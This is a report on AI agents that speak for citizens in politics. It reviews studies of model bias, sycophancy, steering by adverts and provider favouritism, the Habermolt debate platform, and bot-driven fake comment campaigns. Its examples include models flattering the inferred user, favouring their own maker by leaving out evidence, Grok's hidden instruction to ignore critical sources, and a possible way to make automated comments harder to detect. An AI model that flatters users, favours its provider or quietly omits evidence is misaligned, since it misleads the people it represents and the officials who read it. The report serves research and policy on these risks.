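| Training | The model leans towards cutting the bus when her own view is unclear | Ask the same question for many different users and compare the answers |
| Default wording | Her letter sounds calmer or more certain than she is | Compare people's own texts with the agent's versions |
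| Refusals | The agent declines to argue her side | Request letters for both sides and count refusals |
| Choice of issues | The agent never tells her about the consultation | Compare its alerts with the full list of consultations |
| Ranking of options | It lists a replacement taxi above keeping the bus | Shuffle the options and repeat the request |
| Advertising | A taxi firm pays for that position | Look for labels, and compare accounts with and without adverts |
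| Access to her profile | The provider uses or sells what it knows about her politics | Very little, beyond privacy policies, data requests and leaks |

Most of these checks need many answers. If an agent recommends a proposal 55% of the time when it benefits the provider and 50% of the time otherwise, an auditor would need about 1,600 answers in each case for an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

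Refusals are the easiest kind of steering to notice, although people disagree about which ones are justified. *Free Speech and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes complaints that chatbots' content rules are too strict and others that they are too lax. A safety rule can also block political speech by accident. Some models refused to discuss biological research in the budget experiment by Anthis and colleagues, and the same rule might block a resident's objection to a new laboratory.

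### Political lean depends on who asks, and for what

Researchers have mostly looked for bias from training, usually by giving models political questionnaires. In *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, Törnberg and Schimmel (2026) gave three questionnaires to six models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and collected 30,990 answers. All six models leaned left. On the 500 survey questions that most divide Americans by party, their answers were closer to Democrats' answers 70% to 77% of the time. That share fell to between 14% and 43% when the user claimed to be a conservative Republican, and rose to between 85% and 93% when the user claimed to be a progressive Democrat.

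The models' answers seem to adapt to the likely questioner. When asked what an unidentified user wanted to hear, the models chose the Democratic answer 75% of the time. An advocacy agent has a profile of the person it represents, so its default political lean may matter less than the usual audits suggest. But adapting to a label can also misrepresent people: if the porter's profile describes her as conservative, her agent may attribute conservative opinions to her on subjects she has never discussed. *Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records* (Chen and Elderson Nosti, 2026) compares models' predicted votes with real ones, which at least ties an audit to decisions that politicians had to make.

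What the user asks the model to do matters as well. Pradhan, Fore and colleagues (2026), in *Advising or Convincing?*, put 220 contested questions to six models. They first made each model choose a side. In new conversations, they asked it to argue for a given side, or to help a user who was leaning one way. Two other models scored each reply from −4 to 4, with positive scores for replies that favoured the side the model had chosen. If *a* is the score when the user wants or leans towards the model's side, and *b* is the score when the user wants or leans towards the other side, then

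influence of the model's own position = (a + b) / 2

influence of the user's position = (a − b) / 2

A perfect advocate scores 4 and −4, so its own position has an influence of 0 and the user's has an influence of 4. For a model that scores 3 and −1, its own position has an influence of 1 and the user's has an influence of 2, because the model follows the user but also favours its own position.

When the models had to argue for a given side, the user's position had an average influence of 3.87 and the model's own position had almost none. When users wanted help making up their minds about public policy, GPT-5.6 Terra and two of the open models largely went along with the user, while Grok 4.6 pushed its own view more. Claude Sonnet 5 and Muse Glimmer gave no verdict in about 88% of their replies.

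Across all subjects, 46% of replies criticised the user's position one-sidedly when the user leaned against the model's side, compared with 16% when the user leaned the same way. Of the critical replies, 85% didn't mention that the model had a view of its own.

So if the porter tells her agent to defend the 4 a.m. bus, any of these models will probably defend it wholeheartedly. If she asks whether to accept a taxi instead, the answer may depend on which company's model she uses. An agent working on a standing instruction may have to decide this before it drafts anything, and nobody will see it do so. Fulay and colleagues found a similar pull when models judged what was good for voters.

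### How AI drafts change the writer

An agent can argue for a person's actual position and still change how that person comes across. *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions* (Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026) reports the experiments closest so far to real advocacy writing. In the main one, 1,501 British adults wrote paragraphs on political proposals. Claude, ChatGPT or DeepSeek then wrote a version for each person, who could edit it until it reflected their opinion. About 10,000 other people rated the paragraphs without knowing which ones involved AI.

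On scales from 0 to 100, the AI versions made writers seem 4.5 points more extreme, 7.8 points more confident and 3.7 points less angry. They also made writers seem better educated and richer. A letter from the porter might therefore read like one from a well-paid professional, and an official might not realise how much the porter stands to lose.

The AI versions also made people seem more alike on 22 of the 29 qualities that readers judged, which is direct evidence of uniformity in political writing. The opinions that agents post on Habermolt are also rather uniform. All three companies' models changed readers' impressions in broadly the same directions, which suggests a common side effect of training more than any one company's politics.

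Most of the writers disliked the idea of AI making their opinions look more extreme, but they edited only 23% of the drafts and preferred the AI version to their own 63% of the time. In a follow-up with 669 people, warning them about these specific distortions did not reliably change either figure. Instructing the model to preserve the writer's position did not help either. The researchers reduced the distortion by generating several drafts and using a trained scoring model to choose among them, but people liked the results less. A provider that competes for users therefore has little reason to fix the problem.

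AI suggestions can also affect which points people raise. *Reactive Writers* (2026) analysed 1,291 sessions in which people wrote about social media. Those who received AI suggestions covered a narrower range of topics, and the topics differed according to whether the assistant was positive or critical.

### Can a biased assistant change its user's mind?

Other researchers have deliberately biased an assistant to see whether its users' views change. In *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making* (Fisher, Feng and colleagues, 2024), 299 American Democrats and Republicans divided a city's spare money among four services, discussed the split with a chatbot, and then revised it. Democrats who got a conservative chatbot took an average of 5.7 percentage points from education and gave 5.5 more to veterans. Republicans who got a liberal one took an average of 6.6 points from public safety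 and gave 5.0 more to education. About half of those with a biased chatbot noticed the bias, but the study found no sign that noticing it protected them. The chatbot used GPT-3.5, an old model, and the researchers measured views only immediately afterwards.

Biased writing suggestions from an AI can shift people's views without any conversation. *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023) tested this on a single subject, whether social media is good for society. Larger experiments from 2026, reported in Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, involved more than 2,500 people and covered subjects such as the death penalty and voting rights for felons. Participants who saw biased suggestions ended up almost half a point closer to the AI's position on a five-point scale, even if they had accepted none of them. A disclaimer that the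 AI could make mistakes didn't protect them. About three-quarters of the people who had AI help thought the suggestions were reasonable and balanced.

A different warning worked much better. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026), 3,208 Americans talked with a chatbot that tried to change their views on housing or another political subject. Without a warning, their views moved by about 8 points out of 100. The shift was 48% smaller among people who saw a short notice that chatbots can be instructed to persuade and may present one side selectively. Also telling people which side the chatbot would take made no significant difference. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026), an experiment with 2,144 people, found that ChatGPT persuaded people less after they had read that it was politically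 biased.

The notice may have worked because it told people about a motive to look out for, while "can make mistakes" sounds like a warning about errors in things like dates and sums. It also came before a conversation in which the chatbot openly argued. Someone approving a pleasant draft in her own name has less reason to be on guard. A provider would also have to show such a notice about its own product.

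These experiments show that deliberate steering could work. They don't show that any provider does it, because the researchers supplied the bias themselves.

### Agents that drift during a debate

The model's own position may also influence agents when they talk to each other. In 2024 Amir Taubenfeld and colleagues had agents with Republican, Democratic and neutral identities debate subjects such as gun violence. According to Bandaru, Bindley and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing Political Bias in LLMs through Structured Multi-Agent Debate*, the agents' attitudes all converged on a left-leaning position. When Taubenfeld's team retrained the models to hold different biases, the agents drifted towards those instead. The model was therefore causing the drift, and whoever trains it could choose the direction.

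Bandaru and colleagues tested the same idea with five models and ten rounds of debate. The Republican agents shifted towards the Democratic agents' positions, which hardly changed. When agents of the same party talked among themselves, they sometimes became more extreme in this later study, but not in Taubenfeld's.

Both studies mostly used small models that are now old, and they gave the agents a party label or an invented biography, whereas an advocacy agent would have an interview with a real person. In the much newer budget experiments by Anthis and colleagues, agents moved the result towards their principals' wishes, so any drift doesn't cancel out representation. But *Emergence of Biased Consensus in Multi-Agent LLM Debates* (2026) found collective bias in debates about investments, and in its mathematical model, such bias appears once the agents' tendency to conform passes a threshold.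 Agents that agree as readily as those in the open-ended trials by Anthis and colleagues may well have passed that threshold.

### Adverts

OpenAI began testing adverts in ChatGPT in January 2026. Within six weeks, according to *Just Ask for a Table* (2026), they were reportedly earning at a rate of about $100 million a year. The paper builds on a test in which most of 23 models, after a gentle nudge from the operator, recommended a sponsored flight that cost about twice as much as the alternative. The nudge stopped working when the user added a short request for a comparison table.

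Labelling adverts may not be enough. *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026) points out that an answer can be accurate and balanced and still direct people towards what an advertiser sells. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) examines an even less visible method, in which a shopping agent steers people by choosing which questions to ask. Its test used simulated shoppers, but the method would suit an advocacy agent's opening interview. If the agent asks the porter about fares but not about her working hours, her profile will contain no reason to save the 4 a.m. bus. None of these tests involved a citizen's message to government, so it is an inference that steering would work the same way in politics.

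### When the citizen opposes the provider

Providers also lobby, sometimes about agents themselves. *AI agents are getting a lobby group in DC* (Albergotti, 2025) reported in October 2025 that Anthropic, the software company Intuit and others had formed the Agentic Futures Initiative to inform lawmakers about agents. One issue at stake is whether agents will work across companies' platforms or lock users in. If the porter supported a bill that would force providers to let her take her profile elsewhere, and her own provider opposed it, her agent would have to argue against its own provider.

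No published study seems to have tested for provider steering in agents that represent citizens. In the nearest test, *Corporate Loyalty*, Finke and Casper (2026) had 21 models from seven companies discuss 206 negative news stories about those companies. They measured how much more favourably each company's models treated stories about their own company, after allowing for how other models treated the same stories. A score of 0 means no favouritism, and a score of 1 would mean that the models were wholly favourable about their own company and wholly unfavourable about the rest.

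xAI's models scored 0.15, DeepSeek's 0.08, Anthropic's 0.05 and OpenAI's 0.04. Google's, Meta's and Alibaba's models showed no clear favouritism. In one of the most extreme cases, the researchers gave DeepSeek V4 Pro an article about OpenAI's claim that DeepSeek had improperly harvested its data. Asked whether this was a reason to regulate DeepSeek more, the model answered that it was not, and brought up the lawsuits against OpenAI. In all four companies that showed favouritism, the newest model showed the least. That could be progress, or newer models may be better at recognising a test.

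*Value Leakage* (Betley, Treutlein and colleagues, 2026) shows how a model can favour its provider without saying anything false. In one test, a user with an interesting job had an offer of better-paid but duller work, and asked for research on how much interesting work matters. When the offer came from Anthropic, 50% of Claude Fable 5's answers cited a paper on how employees can reshape dull jobs, compared with only 15% when the user would be leaving Anthropic. The model mentioned a possible conflict of interest in about 55% of answers in the first case and 6% in the second. OpenAI's models showed no such bias, and Google's Gemini slightly disfavoured Google. The researchers developed their tests mainly on Claude, so the results don't rank the companies fairly. An agent writing to a legislator about a bill also chooses which studies to cite, and the legislator would have no way of knowing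 which ones it left out.

Such favouritism may be unintentional. Finke and Casper think a company might cause it deliberately, but that it might also come from training on text written by loyal employees or develop in a model independently. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) found that models preferred whichever company went with the identity researchers had given them, even when both were fictitious. This makes an accidental cause more plausible.

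There has been at least one deliberate attempt to protect a provider's owner. In February 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok had a one-line instruction to ignore sources saying that Elon Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. xAI blamed an employee and removed the instruction. The case affected answers to questions, not letters to officials.

In a proper test, researchers would ask agents from several companies to write for and against two similar bills, one that burdens the agent's own maker and one that burdens a competitor. They could then compare refusals, the strength of the arguments and the evidence cited. Pradhan and colleagues used five subjects, including how much authority AI systems should have over what people believe, and the models argued both sides of that one at nearly full strength. An agent therefore seems unlikely to openly sabotage the porter's letter. It is more likely to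 omit a damaging study or never tell her about the bill.

### Making the agent answer to its user

In 2025 Sayash Kapoor, Noam Kolt and Seth Lazar called for *agent advocates*, user-controlled agents that would protect their users from the power of large platforms. Anthis and colleagues compare such an agent to a lawyer who works for one client. A tenants' union could run one, store its members' profiles and publish the agent's instructions. That would address a provider's influence over advertising, issue selection and the use of profiles. But the union would probably still have to rent or download somebody else's model, including any biases left by its training.

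#### A duty of loyalty

The law could require providers to be as loyal to their users as lawyers must be to their clients. Under the American Bar Association's model rules, a lawyer whose own interests might seriously limit the work must turn down the case, unless they can still represent the client competently and the client gives informed written consent. Under a similar rule, a provider lobbying on a bill would have to tell the porter and offer to pass her letter to a competitor's model.

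The legal scholar Jack Balkin has proposed similar duties for online platforms. Lina Khan and David Pozen replied in 2019 that a company can hardly be loyal to its users if its shareholders profit from exploiting them. Breaches would also be hard to prove. A client can show that her lawyer missed a deadline, but the bias towards Anthropic in the job experiment appears only across hundreds of answers, so regulators would have to do the testing.

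An agent's behaviour also depends on whom it treats as its client. *Loyalty Capture* (2026) tested eight leading models in simulated organisations and found that they favoured the personal interests of the person they reported to, even at the organisation's expense. An agent for a residents' association might similarly favour the chair who instructs it.

#### Portable profiles and open models

If the porter could move her profile easily, she could give two companies' agents the same task and compare the drafts. Gudiño-Rosero's hope that competition will keep providers honest depends on users being able to do this. But switching can't correct a distortion that all the models share, like the one Röttger and colleagues found, and few people will leave an agent whose drafts they prefer to their own. A portable file of someone's political views and bargaining limits would also be valuable to thieves.

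People outside the company that made a model can examine and alter its internal activity only if the model is open. In three open models, Pradhan and colleagues could detect from this activity which side the model favoured. For the open model that followed users most closely on public policy, they identified the side correctly 88% of the time, compared with 53% for a simple baseline. In two of the three, altering the activity reversed the advice. However, open models also steered users in the same study, so being able to inspect a model doesn't make it neutral.

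#### Approved lists

A public body could publish a list of agents that had passed an audit, but the list's value would depend heavily on the test used. The usual test of even-handedness asks a model to argue both sides, and all six of Pradhan and colleagues' models would have passed it, including those that steered people who asked for advice. An approval would also be out of date whenever the provider updated its model. And a transport authority that decides which agents may comment on its plans has an obvious reason to prefer agents that are less likely to challenge them. It would be better to use an independent auditor and make the list advisory, so that agents could be heard without being on it.

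#### A publicly funded agent

The basic agents that Krier wants governments to provide could run without adverts and would have no shareholders. Sanders and Schneier have argued for publicly developed AI, and Swiss public institutions released an open model called Apertus in 2025. But the porter would then be complaining to the state through an agent that the state provides, and the state could weaken the agent, cut its budget or read her profile.

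Legal aid in the United States shows how a government can restrict the advocates it funds. Congress created the Legal Services Corporation in 1974 to fund lawyers for people who can't afford one. In 1996 it barred organisations that received this money from most lobbying, from class actions and from challenging welfare laws. The Supreme Court struck down the last restriction in *Legal Services Corporation v. Velazquez* (2001), but the ban on class actions remains. A publicly funded AI agent would need several years' funding at a time, a board that ministers couldn't dismiss, and user profiles stored where officials couldn't read them. Even with these protections, people should be free to use a different agent, particularly when their complaint is about the government that funds the public one.

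## A public platform where agents deliberate for their users

Most of the experiments described so far ended soon after the agent had spoken, so they can't show whether people monitor an agent that keeps working for them. Some evidence comes from Habermolt, a website that Joseph Low and Oscar Duys built during a research fellowship and opened to anyone who wanted an agent to debate for them. When Low and colleagues described it in May 2026, it had hosted 140 debates, and its 159 agents had posted 2,404 opinions.

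### How the site works

A new user chats with an agent, which asks about her values and saves what it considers worth keeping in a written profile. Its choice of questions can affect the views she expresses. In *Delegating Deliberation to AI Representatives*, Low and Duys give the example of a debate on banning social media for under-15s. A parent leans towards a ban if the agent asks how much she worries about children's mental health online, but against one if it asks whether the state should decide what teenagers do online.

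After that, the agent looks through the open debates on a timer the user sets and joins those where it judges that it knows her well enough. It writes an opinion of two to four sentences based only on her profile. Its instructions require a clear claim in the first sentence and forbid words such as "however", though it may say that she has no clear position. She can also choose a debate herself, and the agent then interviews her on that subject before it writes.

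All agents hosted by the site run on Google's Gemini 3 Flash. Users can instead run their own agent with a program called OpenClaw and connect it to the site, and that agent may use a different model.

Each debate aims to produce a single statement that the participants can share. Agents can read all the opinions and propose statements. Every agent ranks the proposals, and the Schulze method picks the winner by comparing them in pairs. Debates stay open until their creator closes them, so a new proposal often arrives after other agents have ranked the rest. The site then inserts it in the middle of each existing ranking. If an agent has ranked statements A, B, C and D, a new statement E goes between B and C, and the agent can move E the next time it runs.

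This is a sensible stopgap, but it treats an agent that has never read E as lukewarm about it. Low and colleagues found that each agent submitted exactly one ranking per debate, which they present as a sign of how little agents revise their rankings. Some statements may therefore have won partly because of agents that never assessed them.

Users can edit their profile, opinions, rankings and proposals at any time, and the site immediately recalculates the result. To bring users back, the site sends each of them a weekly email that leads with the unreviewed action most likely to misrepresent them, as scored by a language model. However, the model can compare actions only with the stored profile. If the hospital porter's agent had wrongly recorded that she works days, an opinion dismissing night buses would look safe.

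### Opinions that sound alike

Low and colleagues didn't know what users would have written themselves, so they measured how similar the opinions within each debate were. An *embedding model* turns a text into a list of numbers, and texts with similar content get similar lists. *Cosine similarity* compares two lists and gives a score near 0 for unrelated texts and 1 for identical ones.

| How the agent produced the opinion | Average similarity | Opinions |
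|---|---|---|
| From the profile, without the user | 0.745 | 766 |
| By an agent hosted outside the site | 0.747 | 107 |
| After an interview on the topic | 0.649 | 33 |

In the most extreme debate, 36 of the 54 opinions that agents wrote without their users began with the same phrase, "Technical safety governance is". The agents hosted elsewhere presumably ran on a wider range of models, but their opinions were no more varied, so Low and colleagues suspect that language models in general share this tendency.

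Longer profiles didn't make agents' opinions more distinct. If anything, opinions from agents with longer profiles were slightly more like the others, with a correlation of 0.15. A long profile may contain nothing about the subject under debate. All but one of the agents in the "technical safety governance" debate had what Low and colleagues call a substantial profile, but the threshold was only 200 characters, or two to three sentences. An agent that knows so little about its user probably shouldn't have joined the debate.

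The figure of 0.745 doesn't prove that the agents were repeating one another. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) found that answers to the same prompt had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72 even when they expressed genuinely different ideas. Scores vary between embedding models, and Low and colleagues don't name the one they used, so the comparison is rough.

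The gap between 0.745 and 0.649 is more informative because both figures come from the same measure. But the lower figure is based on 33 opinions from people who chose to be interviewed, perhaps often because they had something particular to say. Low and colleagues argue that the mix of users can't explain the whole gap, but it could explain much of it, since there were so few interviews and users chose the debates.

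The similarity of agents' opinions is also a poor measure of how faithfully they represent their users. If forty users agree, forty similar opinions represent them well, but an agent that invented an unusual view for its user would score better for being distinctive. Habermolt's users may well agree with each other more than the public does, because they are hardly a cross-section of citizens. Its makers promoted it on Product Hunt, a website for launching new technology products, and decorated it with lobsters. Low and colleagues acknowledge in a directory of civic technology that it looks like a "meme site".

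The British writing experiment by Röttger and colleagues provides stronger evidence that agents need to hear from people on the topic itself. It randomly varied how much the AI learned about each writer's opinion. When the AI received only a rating of how far the writer agreed with a proposal, its version shifted readers' impressions by an average of 10.5 points on scales from 0 to 100. Bullet points barely reduced the shift, to 10.2. Giving the AI the writer's own full paragraph reduced it much more, to 6.0 points when the AI had to "improve" the text and 4.8 when it had to "rewrite" it, though some distortion remained.

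A direct test of fidelity would compare agents' opinions with those of real people. *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026) did this for a 2017 South Korean panel on whether to resume building two nuclear reactors. For each model, the researchers built 498 agents from panel members' survey records and had them debate in groups of six. The agents reproduced neither the panel's starting opinions nor its later changes of mind. The researchers gave them only each person's age, sex, province, occupation and party, so an agent that had interviewed its user might do better. Habermolt could test this by asking some users to write their own opinions before they see what their agents wrote.

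### Ten ways to write one statement

Low and colleagues also tested whether Habermolt's process produces good shared statements. For each of ten debates, they compared the site's winning statement with those from nine other methods. Two AI judges, GPT-5.4 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, scored every statement on two qualities.

For *representativeness*, the judge read each agent's profile and opinion, then chose between the statement and a baseline that one model had written from all the opinions in a single step. The score is the share of agents for whom the judge preferred the statement, excluding cases where its choice between the two depended on their order. For *actionability*, the judge scored the statement from 1 to 5. A statement that scores 2 suggests a kind of action without naming who must take it, while one that scores 4 is precise enough for a civil servant to draft a regulation from.

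| Method | Representativeness (GPT, Claude) | Actionability (GPT, Claude) |
|---|---|---|
| Habermolt's own process | 0.62, 0.93 | 2.2, 1.5 |
| Same rankings, different counting rule | 0.57, 0.88 | 2.3, 1.6 |
| One model, told to be specific | 0.26, 0.87 | 3.9, 2.9 |
| One model, baseline | 0.50, 0.50 | 1.8, 1.4 |
| One model writes 15 options, agents rank them | 0.24, 0.36 | 2.3, 1.8 |

None of the other five methods beat Habermolt's process on either quality. This surprised Low and colleagues, who had worried that agents would write proposals to win rather than to represent their users. Methods in which a separate model wrote the proposals and agents only ranked them did worse.

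They conclude that the two qualities conflict. Nearly every agent in a debate about buses could accept that night workers need reliable transport. A proposal to fund the 4 a.m. bus for two years by adding 5p to daytime fares would be more useful to an official, but people who don't want to pay the 5p would stop supporting it.

How much representativeness a council would lose by asking for specific statements depends heavily on which model judges them. With GPT as the judge, telling a model to be specific cuts representativeness from 0.62 to 0.26. With Claude as the judge, it falls only from 0.93 to 0.87 while actionability almost doubles, a trade-off many councils would gladly accept. Low and colleagues average the two judges' scores in their main chart, which hides this disagreement. No users judged the statements. If an agent's opinion misrepresents its user, a statement that matches the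 opinion will score well and still misrepresent her.

The winning statements on Habermolt were vague, even though agents there have instructions to rank vague statements low. Low and Duys compare the process to a popularity contest in which bland statements do well because nobody objects to them. Low and colleagues suggest having a model rewrite the winning statement to make it more specific. The agents would then need to vote again, because some of their users might reject the added details.

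### How often users checked their agents

Site-hosted agents had posted opinions for 91 users, and only 8 of those users had ever revised one. Low and Duys first treated revision as an afterthought but now think it deserves the most attention. They write that if people never come back, the agent ends up reflecting the company that built its model.

The other 83 users may have been satisfied, or they may never have looked. They had nothing at stake in the debates, so they had little reason to check. People might take more care over a letter to their own council. But even software practitioners, whose agents can do real damage to their work, don't always check carefully. In a survey reported in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), 42.1% said that they sometimes reduce or skip their review of an agent's reasoning because of time, fatigue or too much information. About a third paid less attention once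 an agent had performed reliably a few times.

Checking doesn't always work either. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) studied 36 people supervising AI agents. The participants ran tests and inspected the results, but often not in a way that would have exposed a hidden defect. Their success at finding defects varied a lot between tasks, while their confidence hardly changed. A citizen who reads her agent's letter has a similar problem, because a missing argument is much harder to spot than a false sentence.

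The best evidence of what Habermolt's agents got wrong comes from the few users who complained. Low and colleagues examined 12 exchanges in which a user told the agent how it had misrepresented them. Roughly half the complaints followed a special email that pointed out risky opinions, so these exchanges don't show how often people complain unprompted.

Many users wanted to tone down an overstatement. One changed a description of AI from "essential" to "supporting" infrastructure, and another changed "always" to "generally" and added an exception for national security. Others wanted to restore a second consideration that the agent had dropped. One user complained, "I don't even know what this is saying." The overstatements and omissions are what one would expect from instructions that forbid hedging and presenting both sides. The designers wanted opinions that didn't all sound like balanced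 summaries, but some of the results seem to have been more certain than the users were.

Nine of the 12 exchanges ended with a saved revision. In two of these, the user had to write whole sentences by hand to get the opinion right. In one of the exchanges that users abandoned, the user objected that central planning had failed in the Soviet Union. The agent accepted the point but kept its conclusion in favour of a world government.

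Even a successful correction usually updates only the profile, which changes what the agent writes next but leaves its earlier opinions in similar debates as they were. If the porter's agent had misstated her view of bus fares in twelve debates, she would have to find and fix each one. An agent therefore takes more work to correct the more it does for its user. The site also can't distinguish a user correcting a mistake from one who has changed her mind. Low and colleagues propose asking the user which it is, and splitting the profile into separate entries that the site can trace to the opinions they influenced.

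### Why people can approve of agents that sound alike

These results look much worse than the favourable ratings people gave their agents in other studies, partly because the studies tested different things. In the 746-person study by Anthis and colleagues, each agent had just interviewed its participant on the topic, and participants generally felt accurately represented. The closest match on Habermolt is the small group of opinions that followed a topic interview, and those were the most varied.

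People also use a lenient standard when they approve a text. Participants in *Reactive Writers* accepted AI suggestions they merely didn't disagree with, including points they hadn't thought of and wouldn't have written. In the experiment by Röttger and colleagues, 52% of those who preferred the AI's paragraph to their own said it reflected their opinion better. They may have been right, since many people struggle to put their views into words.

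But a change that pleases each writer can still make the group's writing more alike. Röttger and colleagues found that AI changed the weakest writing most. Writers who had sounded unusually unsure gained about 18 points in apparent confidence, while those who already sounded confident gained fewer than 3. The first group may well have been pleased, but readers found it harder to tell who was sure.

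Suppose a hundred residents want to keep the 4 a.m. bus. A porter needs it to get home, a baker needs it to get to work, and a student feels unsafe walking. If every agent writes that reliable night transport is essential to a fair city, all hundred residents can honestly approve the sentence. The transport authority then receives the same argument a hundred times and learns nothing about the porter, the baker or the student. An agent could avoid much of this by first asking its user a few questions about the bus. This needn't take long, but the agent could no longer do the whole job without the user's involvement.

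## Case reports of automated comment campaigns

Every opinion on Habermolt came from an agent that somebody had chosen to set up. Government bodies have had more trouble with messages that nobody authorised. Most of the evidence of this comes from case reports, in which a prosecutor, official, academic or journalist reconstructs one campaign after it has ended. A good case report can establish that a campaign faked its comments, and sometimes who paid for them. Case reports can't show how common such campaigns are, because they cover only the ones that were detected.

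### The 2017 net neutrality docket

Net neutrality is the principle that internet providers should treat all traffic alike and not block, slow or charge extra for particular sites. In 2017 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates American telecoms, received over 22 million comments on its proposal to repeal net neutrality rules. A 2021 investigation by New York's Attorney General, Letitia James, found that nearly 18 million of them were fake, according to the Washington Examiner's *Broadband companies paid for millions of fake anti-net neutrality comments to FCC*.

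Both sides of the debate submitted fake comments. Broadband for America, a coalition of large internet providers and trade groups, wanted the rules repealed. It paid $4.2 million for a campaign that produced 8.5 million fake comments, or about 50 cents each, according to Axios' *Investigation shows paid campaign flooded FCC with fake comments* (2021). The coalition hired six "lead generators", firms that collect people's contact details and sell them to marketers. These firms were supposed to attract people to websites with gift cards and prize draws, then ask them to support repeal. Nearly all of them made up the responses instead, according to a passage of James's report quoted by Common Dreams (2021). Fortune (2021) reported that internal documents described the aim as giving the FCC's chairman "volume and intellectual cover" for repeal.

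James's investigators also traced over 7.7 million fake comments in favour of net neutrality to a 19-year-old college student, who had used software to invent names and addresses and submit the comments automatically. He produced almost as many fakes as the industry had with a budget of millions. Another 1.6 million or so comments in favour of net neutrality also carried invented names, but the investigators couldn't find out who sent them.

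The industry's fake comments used the names of real people, who could object when they found out. The student's fake comments carried less risk of complaint because he had invented the names. Some of the people whose names the industry used wrote to the FCC's chairman, Ajit Pai, asking him to investigate, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *N.Y. Attorney General* (2021). BuzzFeed News published its own investigation in 2019, two years before James finished hers.

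About four-fifths of the docket was fake. The industry's comments alone made up nearly 40% of the docket, according to BuzzFeed News' *A New Report Details A “Secret Campaign”*. The two sides had similar numbers of fakes, and adding equal numbers to both sides makes public opinion look more evenly divided than it is. For example, if 4 million genuine comments had split 80% to 20%, adding 9 million fakes to each side would have made the split look like 55% to 45%.

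The FCC repealed the rules anyway in December 2017. The commissioners wrote in their order that they had not relied on comments without substance, including the many near-identical messages for and against. Most of them had supported repeal from the start, so the fake comments may well not have affected the result.

James could not reverse a federal decision, but she pursued the firms, and Fluent, Opt-Intelligence and React2Media agreed to pay $4.4 million, according to Next TV's *New York AG Report Slams Broadband Net Neutrality Campaign*. The broadband companies paid no penalty because James found no evidence that they knew directly about the fraud, though she criticised them for ignoring warning signs. Three of the lead generators had also worked on more than 100 unrelated campaigns. According to a press release from her office, reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2021), these campaigns produced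 over a million fake comments on other regulations and 3.5 million fake signatures on letters and petitions.

### The UK's 2023 vaping consultation

In October 2023 the UK government asked the public about two plans. One would stop anyone born from 2009 onwards from ever legally buying tobacco, and the other would make vaping less attractive to children, partly by restricting disposable vapes. The government received 118,756 responses over eight weeks. Officials concluded that automated programs had submitted 90,835 of them (UK government, *Creating a smokefree generation and tackling youth vaping consultation*, 2024).

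In October 2026, Nason Maani of the University of Edinburgh and Anna Gilmore of the University of Bath published a study in *Tobacco Control* of automated responses to a UK consultation on disposable vapes. The programs, or bots, left all 27 boxes for written comments empty, and all but two of the 90,835 responses answered only three questions. Over 99.9% of these opposed restrictions on disposable vapes, and the same number listed social media as how the respondent had heard about the consultation. Maani and Gilmore think the scale and consistency of the responses suggest a coordinated campaign, but they could not identify the sender. Bot Mutiny's *UK Disposable Vapes Consultation* (2026) describes the study at length.

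The officials identified the bots from data that didn't fit the route a person takes through the online form, and from many duplicate responses sent in quick succession from a small number of IP addresses. Maani and Gilmore couldn't check this because the health department refused their first request for the data on grounds of cost, and later withheld technical and demographic details under exemptions for national security and law enforcement. It is hard to explain innocently why 90,833 responses all left the same 27 boxes blank, but the classification still rests on the department's word.

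Bots accounted for 76% of the responses, enough to reverse the apparent result. Among the valid respondents who answered the question, 79.6% supported restrictions on disposable vapes. If the department had counted every response, 81.3% would have appeared to oppose them. At most about 5,000 valid respondents were opponents of the restrictions, so the bots outnumbered them by at least 18 to 1.

The respondents who remained after the bots were removed had chosen to take part, so they weren't a representative sample of the public. Nearly half of the individuals were aged 35 to 54, compared with about a quarter of the population. Of the valid respondents who answered the question, 69% wanted a complete ban on the sale and supply of disposable vapes.

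The department excluded the bots before it analysed the responses, and the ban went ahead. A spokesperson later told the Guardian that its controls had "worked effectively in this case".

#### Were they AI bots?

Maani and Gilmore didn't say what technology had produced the responses. The University of Bath's *Study documents attempt at large-scale bot interference in a public health consultation* (2026) describes them as automated and bot-generated but doesn't attribute them to AI. When the study came out, AI was nevertheless named as the source in several headlines, including the Guardian's and that of Bowthorpe (2026), *Most responses to smoking bill consultation ‘generated by AI bots’*.

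The evidence fits a simple script that repeatedly sends the same few answers to a web form. Programmers have been able to write such scripts for decades. ChatGPT was almost a year old by then, so the sender could have asked a chatbot to write the script, but the responses themselves show no sign of a language model because they contain no written text.

A sender who did use a language model could have submitted tens of thousands of different comments, each with its own reasons for liking disposable vapes. If the program had also completed the form in the normal way and used many internet connections, officials would have had much less evidence that the comments were automated. Catching this crude attempt is therefore little evidence that they would catch a more careful one.

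The number of responses would not have shown whether real people sent them, either. In an earlier UK consultation on plain packaging for cigarettes, 665,989 of 668,433 responses came from organised campaigns, but real people may have sent many of them.

### Southern California's gas-appliance rules

The South Coast Air Quality Management District regulates air pollution for about 17 million people in and around Los Angeles. In June 2025 its board considered rules to encourage a move from gas furnaces and water heaters to electric ones. The rules would have required manufacturers to meet rising targets for electric sales and pay a fee on each gas appliance. The agency estimated that the cleaner air would prevent about 2,500 early deaths.

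The board received more than 20,000 emails opposing the rules, while most items on its agenda attract fewer than ten comments. The emails were sent through CiviClick, a Washington, D.C. company that sells advocacy campaign software it advertises as "AI-powered". The Los Angeles Times established this from public records, in an investigation that GovTech republished as *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*. Matt Klink, a public affairs consultant, had hired CiviClick. He is also a partner at a lobbying firm whose clients include Sempra, the parent company of the Southern California Gas Company, which opposed the rules. He did not answer the newspaper's questions about who paid for the campaign, and his firm's work for Sempra doesn't show that Sempra did.

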